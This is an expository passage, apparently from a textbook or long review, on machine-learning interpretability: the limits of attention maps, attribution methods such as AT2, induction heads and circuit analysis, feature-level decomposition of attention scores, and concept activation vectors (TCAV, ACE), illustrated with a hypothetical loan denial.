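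In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for entire networks that make nearly the same predictions as the original but with different attention weights. They call these networks adversarial. Finding one is harder than choosing new weights separately for each text. They found such networks for all four remaining datasets, with F1 scores similar to the originals'. The weights usually could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions, although on the film sentences they could differ almost without limit. On three of the four datasets, the adversarial weights were also poor guides for the simple network. More generally, developers can train models to produce attention maps that mislead viewers about what drives the predictions.

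Jain and Wallace showed that for a given text, other weights would have produced the same output. The reply shows why this does not mean that the network's actual weights fail to explain that output. Their search chose weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes them, so it did not show that any network would produce those weights. The search also had a lot of freedom, because an average film review has 179 words and the network condenses them into a single number. Even if a second explanation exists, the first can still be true.

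Wiegreffe and Pinter do not contest the weak correlations, and call that part of the original paper convincing. Their tests also do not address Serrano and Smith's finding that removing the largest weight usually leaves the decision unchanged. They confirm that models with different attention weights can make the same predictions across a whole dataset, and say this should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of a decision. This leaves a modest claim, that attention weights can give a plausible and partly informative account of a prediction, but whether they do has to be tested for each model and task.

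### Whether a highlighted word helped or hurt

Thompson would take a dark word on a map labelled "deny" as a reason for denial, but raw attention weights do not show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this causes a mistake in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They removed the word or image region with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident. If confidence rose, the highlighted part had been working against the prediction. Because removal can create unnatural inputs, they averaged the results over three removal methods.

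The table gives the share of cases in which the top-scoring part had the wrong sign. Yelp contains business reviews, AG News contains news articles, and VQA 2.0 contains questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight times size of gradient only | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight times sign of gradient only | 16% | 18% | 27% |

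One Yelp review praised the service but also mentioned "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. Raw attention gave positive weights to both the praise and "horrible garbage", because attention weights cannot be negative. Multiplying the weights by the gradient can correct the sign. The size of the gradient also helps on its own, presumably by changing which part scores highest.

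This test favors gradients somewhat, because gradients and removal both measure how the output responds to a change. It also examines only the top-scoring part of each input. Even so, the error rates for raw attention are too high to ignore. When Liu and colleagues added layers to their networks, errors increased for almost every method they tested, so these methods may be even less reliable for much deeper models.

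A map with the right signs may still not help its reader. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, showed 180 people a network's classifications of bird photographs. One group saw only the classifications, five groups also saw heatmaps from different methods, and three saw other kinds of explanation. The participants, who had no background in computer vision, then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. Those who saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw explanations from TCAV, which scores the influence of named concepts, did significantly better than those who saw heatmaps. So did those who saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the network to give another answer.

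Participants rated TCAV 7.4 out of 9 for usefulness and the five heatmap methods between 1.5 and 2.1. Ratings for understandability did not differ significantly. Despite the paper's title, none of the heatmaps showed attention weights. They came from saliency methods such as LIME, applied to a convolutional network, an older design for images. The study is therefore evidence against expecting lay people to anticipate a model's mistakes from heatmaps of any kind. We cannot tell from it whether attention weights are faithful, and we can infer little about loan applications or X-rays from one task with bird photographs.

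### Attention in generative language models

Most of this evidence comes from networks that choose from a fixed list of answers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether changing attention weights changes what text-generating models do. They directed more attention to function words (their term for articles, prepositions and punctuation) because earlier work suggested that these tokens help a model retain context.

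They did this by adding a bonus to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. A bonus of 2 multiplies the exponential of the score by 7.39. But the average attention on function words rose by only 16% to 24%, presumably because the weights still have to sum to 1 and function words are common.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of extra attention to function words |
|---|---|---|
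| GPT-2 | 124 million | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at long ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | Up to 5 points worse |

The gains and losses in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, roughly cancel out. Yet inserting a comma between clauses harmed predictions less than inserting a random word. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of the information their activations hold, not because of how much attention they receive. The comparison is imperfect because the random words were also inserted at random positions.

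The largest of these models has less than 1% as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and none was trained to follow instructions. Dangal and Shakya list further limits. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, whereas many of the missing improvements are at distances of 40 to 90 positions. Each LLaMA result comes from two runs. All the texts were in English, mostly from Wikipedia, and no longer than 512 tokens. Averaging over all heads could also hide a few heads whose attention matters.

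Another of Dangal and Shakya's experiments supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. They gave each model four facts about people with invented names and checked whether it ranked the right name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Average attention at that distance was 82% lower than at five tokens in OPT-1.3B and 90% lower in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The model whose attention fell less also retrieved more names, as one would expect if attention mattered, yet Dangal and Shakya treat these retrieval rates as their best evidence that fading attention does not predict retrieval. Both models retrieved more names as the distance grew, even though average attention fell. That supports their view better, but the spacing between the facts changed as well.

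### Learning which heads to trust

Attention averaged over all heads can explain a prediction poorly even when individual heads are informative. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that his three goals were from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly those three numbers in the report, while two others gave high weights to words with no obvious connection. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

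Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. Suppose one head gives 0.10 to Thompson's income and 0.02 to his address, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.40. A plain average puts the address first, with 0.21 against 0.075. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1 and 0 for these heads, it puts the income first, with 0.10 against 0.02.

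Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from interventions. For each of 2,000 examples, they hid random parts of the text from the model 32 times and recorded how the probability of its answer changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but only needs to happen once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run.

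They tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs for every answer, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed badly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned for a specific task. On questions that require combining two passages, using AT2 to discard unimportant passages improved the models' answers.

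Attention weights can therefore meet a version of Jain and Wallace's first requirement, agreement with other measures of importance, once another method has identified which heads to trust. This is consistent with Dangal and Shakya's results, because they changed all heads by the same rule and reported averages. But AT2 learns from removals, and its main tests also use them. It can predict that an answer would change without a passage, but it can't show how the model used the passage. A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it, because the model may misread it. Readers who use AT2's scores as citations therefore have to check that the cited passages support the answer.

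Long answers raise another problem because a model also draws on what it has already written. If it first calculates Thompson's ratio of debt to income and then cites the ratio as its reason, the final sentence may depend on his income only through the earlier calculation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence back through such intermediate sentences to the prompt. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this tracing made several attribution methods more faithful, including one that multiplies attention by a form of gradient.

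The attention-based method still did worse than removing sentences directly. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions, it scored 0.418 with the tracing, and removal scored 0.307 (lower is better). The test somewhat favours removal because it deletes sentences in the same way. Walker and Ewetz did not include AT2 in the comparison. Their tracing also discards negative influences, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer.

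### What raw weights are still good for

Raw attention weights accurately record where a head gathers information. This is enough to study the head itself, for example to check whether it follows the grammar of a sentence or puts most of its attention on an attention sink. But the weights are misleading when read as a ranking of how much each word mattered to the prediction. They can rank words reasonably well in a network that keeps words separate until its attention layer, but large language models are not built that way.

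Attention weights also take little computation to obtain and can suggest which words affected a prediction. If several heads in the bank's model give heavy weight to "janitor" just before the decision, an engineer has a reason to replace that word and run the application again. The map can be wrong without doing harm here, because the evidence comes from the second run. The weights can also be inputs to a calculation that corrects them using gradients or removals, as AT2 does.

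None of this justifies sending Thompson the attention map. If replacing "janitor" with "accountant" turns the denial into an approval, the bank can tell him that instead.

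## Why an attention head looks where it does

An attention map might show that one head gave "janitor" a weight of 0.67 just before the model denied Thompson's loan, but it would not show what about the word led to that weight. The weight comes from a score, a single number that summarizes how well thousands of numbers at two positions match. Since 2021, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have developed ways to break that score into its component parts.

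### Where to look and what to copy

Besides the three learned tables that produce its queries, keys and values, a head has a fourth, the output table, which prepares what it copies for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these tables act only in pairs. The query and key tables multiply into one table, $W_{QK}$, which scores how well two positions match. The output and value tables multiply into another, $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, a head at position $q$ that draws on positions $k$ computes

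$$\text{score}_{qk}=x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k \qquad\qquad \text{output}_q=\sum_k A_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,x_k$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at a position and $A_{qk}$ is the attention weight that softmax computes from the scores. Elhage and colleagues call the first part the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit.

The separation between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into higher logits for "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in small models.

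In deeper models, an earlier head can change the queries, keys or values of a later one. If it changes the queries or keys, it changes where the later head looks, but the later head's attention map doesn't show that the earlier head caused the change.

### Induction heads

Suppose Thompson's file gives his full name at the top, and the model later has to continue the text after a second "Andre". Treating each name as one token, two heads in different layers can work together to produce "Thompson":

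1. At the first "Thompson", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds to the residual stream the information that this token was "Andre".
2. At the second "Andre", a head in a later layer has a query that matches keys carrying the information "the previous token was Andre". The best match is "Thompson".
3. The OV circuit of this later head copies "Thompson", which raises its logit.

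The later head is an induction head. It continues any pattern A B … A with B, even when the tokens are random, so the pair need not have appeared in training. If A has not occurred before, the head puts its weight on the first token, which serves as an attention sink.

An attention map of the induction head would correctly show that the head copied "Thompson", but it would leave the first "Andre" unshaded, although that word determined where the head looked. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradients can also fail to show this influence. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change in the score barely changes the weight, so the gradient is close to zero.

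Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this description into a test. They gave models a repeated sequence of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if, at each repeated token, it attended to the token that had followed the first time and raised that token's logit. Some heads that passed also matched more abstract patterns. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one followed a sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same categories.

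### Removing and patching heads

Researchers can test what a head does by ablation, removing its output and measuring what changes. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Kadem and Zheng warn that this can create activations unlike any the model normally computes, so a drop in performance may partly reflect those unusual activations rather than the loss of the head. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces this problem.

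Patching replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another. An engineer could run the bank's model on two versions of Thompson's application that differ only in ethnicity. If the model approves one and denies the other, the engineer could copy one head's output from the approved run into the denied run. If the denial then flips to an approval, that head carries some of the information that separates the two decisions.

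Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models to find out how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on. They ran more than 50,000 ablations on the smaller models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. One-layer models normally cannot form these heads, but when the researchers changed the design so that each key included some of the previous token's key, in-context learning appeared in these models too.

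Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models. They showed only that induction heads appeared at the same point in training as a jump in in-context learning, and they acknowledged that something else might cause both. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models somewhat larger than those Olsson and colleagues had ablated, as the models learned artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the drop was not simply due to having fewer heads.

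Ablation can establish that a head matters for a task without explaining why it attends to one word and not another.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this at Anthropic. They used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Because the score multiplies the residual streams at two positions, it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

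$$\text{score}_{qk}=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\,f_j\right)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $f_i$ at the attending position, and $b_j$ is the strength of feature $f_j$ at the position it may attend to. The error terms cover what the autoencoder did not reproduce.

One prompt that Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". They found three kinds of interaction that made the relevant heads attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The numbers below are invented to show how the interactions add up.

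| At the second "Mary" | At "Sue" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 3.0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1.5 |
| Constant bias | Any name | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **5.0** |

The first row is ordinary induction. The second adds a match on meaning, and the third is a general tendency of these heads to attend to names. An attention map would show all three as one dark line. The real sum has many more terms, and Kamath and colleagues call even their fuller account a dramatic oversimplification. The method is useful only when a few terms dominate, as in an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) where one pair of features was much stronger than any other.

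In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is better evidence for the explanation than removing whole heads would be, because the edit changed only where those heads looked, not what they copy from each position.

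They also asked the model to choose the year World War II ended from three options. An earlier version of their method, which took the attention weights as given, showed only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". With the new method, they found a "correct answer" feature at 1945, the year listed under B. Heads attended to this feature whenever the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Adding the feature to a wrong option and suppressing it at the right one changed the model's answer. How the model identified 1945 as correct remained mostly unclear, because the error terms hid the earlier steps.

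Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads flipped the answer to no. The study found no clear evidence for another plausible account, that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. The model seemed to use the same heads to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

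The method depends on the features that the autoencoder happens to find. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start instead from a property that the researcher chooses. They compare query-key pairs that match on this property with pairs that do not, keeping everything else the same, and extract the directions that account for the difference. They checked their method on a small artificial task where a head had to match two known properties. Swapping the directions for both properties between the keys at two positions moved all the attention from one position to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less of it.

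Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. The method can measure how much of a score remains unexplained. Its weakness is that the properties people choose may not be the units the model uses. When a head in the artificial task had too few dimensions for both properties, it mixed them, and the method no longer recovered them correctly.

A list of a head's strongest examples can also hide what suppresses its output. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) described the outputs of heads in GPT-2 as rules. In one illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" more likely, but Montreal followed by "speaks" makes it less likely. Over a quarter of the first-layer features they examined had a suppressing rule like the one for Montreal. The examples that activate a feature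 most strongly rarely reveal such rules, because suppression keeps the feature inactive.

About 100 of the simpler, promoting rules described most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy because it compared the examples that most activated a feature with examples that did not activate it at all.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

All these explanations start from a prompt or task that somebody chose. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) presented a tool for studying what a head does across a broad sample of text, and used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

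The first is an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" has not appeared before. The strongest pair of features links an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break after an "ee" sound. Only this matching is unusual, since the OV circuit then copies the line break just as in ordinary induction.

The second head has three unrelated functions. Earlier work had studied only how it helps track line width, attending from one line break to a previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, the three functions formed separate clusters.

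The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, so the attention maps and the pairs of features suggested that the head handled all of them. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. An explanation that was correct for 1776 would therefore have mispredicted the head's behavior for 1990.

The third head came from the earlier work on multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were of that kind. They included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, and different features were active in each. In every case, though, the head seemed to match content that the model was about to repeat with a place where that content was marked as relevant.

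In the residual stream, the features that mark relevance point in almost unrelated directions, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. This suggests that the head has one general function rather than many. Luger and colleagues call this interpretation their best guess. They had examined only a handful of examples and could not describe the function precisely enough to test it on the rest.

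The fourth head tends to pick out the member of a list that does not belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Random choice would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, a country and its own cities averaged 0.17 in the residual stream. After the head converted them into queries and keys, this fell to −0.47, while the similarity to foreign cities was close to 0. The country's own cities therefore get low scores, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places.

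### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

One of those confusing examples came from a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", this fourth head gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest pair of features matched Ivory Coast at "Ivory" with Zambia at "a", a connection that can't be seen from the word "a" itself.

Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, it was 0.10. These results fit a head that avoids matching a place with its own country. But the median attention across the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so this does not explain why attention was so high with Ivory Coast.

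The Zambia feature had reached "a" through an earlier head, which attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote features for Zambia into the residual stream there. Luger and colleagues established this link from the head's attention and OV circuit rather than by removing the head, so the link is less certain than the effect of changing the country.

A map of the later head's attention could not have revealed the cause, because the cause was not in the token "a". The same could happen in Thompson's application. An earlier head might copy information about his ethnicity to the position of "janitor", and a later head might attend to "janitor" because of that information. The map would then seem to show that the model had used his job.

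### A head's role on one task

Luger and colleagues conclude that what a head does on one task rarely matches what it does on text in general. The line-width head also does jobs unrelated to line breaks, and the answer-selection head has a broader job that only occasionally involves multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues likewise label heads only by their role in a particular prompt and do not expect the labels to hold on other prompts.

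Luger and colleagues chose some of these four heads because earlier studies had described them and others because they stood out, so nobody can infer from them how common each kind of mismatch is. But because such mismatches occur, a bank's engineers who found a head that compares income with occupation in Thompson's file could not assume that it does the same for other applicants, or that switching it off would affect nothing else.

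### Jobs shared between heads

Conversely, several heads can jointly perform one function. In preliminary work, *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified substitute for an attention layer. Each feature in the substitute could combine the attention of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate.

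Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found more direct evidence in a small, 67-million-parameter language model. They split its weight matrices, rather than its activations, into simple components, and most of the query and key components spanned several heads. Removing one query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component had no noticeable effect on that attention.

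Luger and colleagues worry most about heads sharing a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one of them and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. In May 2026, however, they wrote that they knew of no confirmed case of this in a real large language model. Attention to recent tokens does not qualify, because it is easy to see in each head separately.

Ablation is harder to interpret when two heads do the same job, because removing either one may change little even though removing both would do serious damage. Heads can also compensate for each other. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change between about 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later one starts. So if removing a head from the bank's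 model left Thompson's denial unchanged, that would be weak evidence that the head had played no part in it.

Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because positions compete in the softmax. If "janitor" has a score of 5 and its only competitor has a score of 1, "janitor" gets 98% of the attention. If the competitor has a score of 9, "janitor" gets 2%, even though the feature pairs behind its own score haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for all positions, but they still have to search by hand for the competitors that matter. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to the job title if there is one, and otherwise to the income" by giving job titles higher scores. Luger and colleagues note that they would miss such a rule, because they have so far examined only one pair of positions at a time.

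## How a concept activation vector is built and tested

To build a concept activation vector (CAV), a person picks a concept, supplies examples of it and looks for a matching direction in the model's activations. The person chooses the meaning first, whereas Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores with features that an autoencoder had found and someone then had to interpret. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced these vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, along with testing with CAVs (TCAV), which scores how much a concept matters to a class of outputs. They studied networks that classify photographs, and their standard example is whether stripes matter to the class "zebra".

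### From examples to a score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. This is the CAV.
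5. For each image in the class, calculate how fast the logit for that class changes as the activation moves along the CAV.
6. Count the share of images for which the logit rises. This is the TCAV score.

If an activation had only two numbers, the boundary in step 4 would be a line dividing a sheet of paper. With thousands of numbers, it is a flat surface that divides the space in the same way. The shortest route from "not striped" to "striped" is perpendicular to the boundary, and moving an activation parallel to the boundary doesn't change how it is classified. Researchers can also skip the classifier and use the difference in means, as Tripathy and Buckmann did for their mortgage model.

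For step 5, let $a(x)$ be the activation for image $x$ at the chosen layer, $v$ the CAV scaled to length 1, and $g_k$ the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g_k(a(x)+\epsilon v)-g_k(a(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla g_k(a(x))\cdot v$$

The middle expression is the change in the logit per unit of movement along the CAV, for a very small movement. The expression on the right gives the same number with less work: take the gradient of the logit with respect to each number in the activation, multiply each gradient by the matching entry of the CAV, and add up the products. The score for the class is then

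$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of images in class } k \text{ with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of images in class } k}$$

Suppose a layer has two numbers, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four images of zebras.

| Image | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
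| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.3) | 0.06 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept mostly raises the logit, a score near 0 means it mostly lowers it, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so the fourth image counts as much as the second, although its sensitivity is less than a tenth as large. Turning the CAV by 7 degrees, to about (0.50, 0.87), would make the fourth sensitivity slightly negative and cut the score to 0.5. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the method's instability to this hard cut-off at zero.

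A bank could calculate a sensitivity for Thompson's application alone, since $S(x)$ needs only one input. But Kim and colleagues designed their check for chance results to test the score for a class, not a single sensitivity.

### Ruling out meaningless vectors

Such a check is necessary because the procedure always produces a vector, even from two sets of random photographs. The classifier will still draw a boundary between them, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary will still give a TCAV score.

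Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time, which gives 500 CAVs and 500 TCAV scores for the same concept. They then use a two-sided t-test, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. If it does not, they discard the concept for that layer. For example, a "dotted" CAV had produced a high score for zebras in one layer of an image network, and they removed it after it failed the test. In the layers that remained, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture.

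With this many runs, even a very weak effect can pass the significance test. If the 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would be statistically significant, even though the concept raised the logit for barely more than half of the images. Readers therefore need the score as well as the test result. The runs also change only the random photographs, so if the striped photographs happened to show mostly animals, all 500 vectors would share that flaw.

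To catch such a flaw, researchers can sort other photographs by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. A CAV for "model women" ranked photographs of women wearing neckties above other photographs of neckties.

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To separate them, an analyst can replace the random photographs with examples of the alternative concepts, for instance by training the classifier to distinguish striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues call this a relative CAV and used it for many of their findings. A high relative score shows only that the concept matters more than the alternatives the analyst chose. For Thompson's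 bank, the natural relative CAV would contrast applications that say "Caucasian" with otherwise identical ones that say "African American".

### What TCAV found in image networks

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results pointed to biases in the data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was linked to a particular race, which confirmed quantitatively what earlier researchers had noticed in examples. The networks had not been trained to label gender or race.

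The result for "apron" shows that moving activations towards "female" tends to raise the logit for "apron". It does not show how often the network overlooks an apron on a man. Testing that would require photographs of men in aprons. The photographs that define "female" may differ from the comparison set in clothing or setting, and the vector would pick up those differences too.

Kim and colleagues tested the class "dumbbell" using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. "Arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This fits an earlier finding that pictures generated to show what a network associates with dumbbells included an arm holding the weight. Such a test requires a few dozen pictures and access to the network's internals, but no retraining.

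The accuracy of the classifier in step 3 also gives a rough idea of where in the network a concept becomes available. Colours were easy to separate in every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

### A test with captions

Nobody knows exactly why an ordinary network classifies a photograph as a cab, so Kim and colleagues built a case where they could find out approximately. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset the caption always named the right object, and in the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different share of wrong captions.

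A network trained on images with captions that were always correct could classify them using the caption, the object or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues removed the captions and tested the networks again. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object. They also made one CAV from the photographs and another from captioned images in which they had shuffled the pixels outside the caption.

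For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks differed. As captions became less reliable, accuracy without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This is good evidence that the scores can track what a network uses, and few explanation methods had been tested comparably. However, the test was a favourable case, because a caption and a cucumber look nothing alike and appear in different parts of the picture. Gender and clothing, or occupation and income, are much harder to separate.

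Kim and colleagues then checked whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online and showed each person images with maps from one of two networks, one trained on entirely correct captions and the other on entirely random ones. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were.

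Participants identified the more important concept from the maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map led participants to the correct answer, the other did not, so choosing the better map would have required already knowing the answer.

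The participants did not see TCAV scores, so this experiment alone cannot show that people understand TCAV better than heatmaps. Akula and Zhu's later study of bird photographs compared the two and found that TCAV did better. One likely reason is that viewers of a heatmap have to guess what a bright region represents, whereas a TCAV score is labelled with the concept's name.

### Finding concepts automatically

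TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and illustrated. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. ACE cuts about 50 images of a class into patches at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It passes each patch through the network, groups patches with similar activations and discards patches that fit no group well. Each remaining group serves as the examples for a concept, and TCAV scores that concept's importance.

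Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 classes in Inception V3. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst might well have tested the ball without thinking to test jerseys.

In a test of ACE, participants picked the odd one out of six image patches, five of which showed the same concept. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that humans had labelled. Naming the concepts was harder. When 30 people described each one in a word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it. If nearly half of readers would describe a concept differently, any label the analyst puts beside its score is partly the analyst's own interpretation.

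The concepts affected the network's predictions. Removing the five most important ones from images caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. In another test, Ghorbani and colleagues placed patches of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these images correctly. However, ACE finds only concepts that appear within a patch of an image, so it would miss a concept that depends on how the parts fit together.

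### Chess concepts that people did not have

ACE searches for concepts that people would recognise. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human, so it may also have concepts that people lack. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already found that many of its internal representations correspond to human chess concepts, even though it had never seen a human game.

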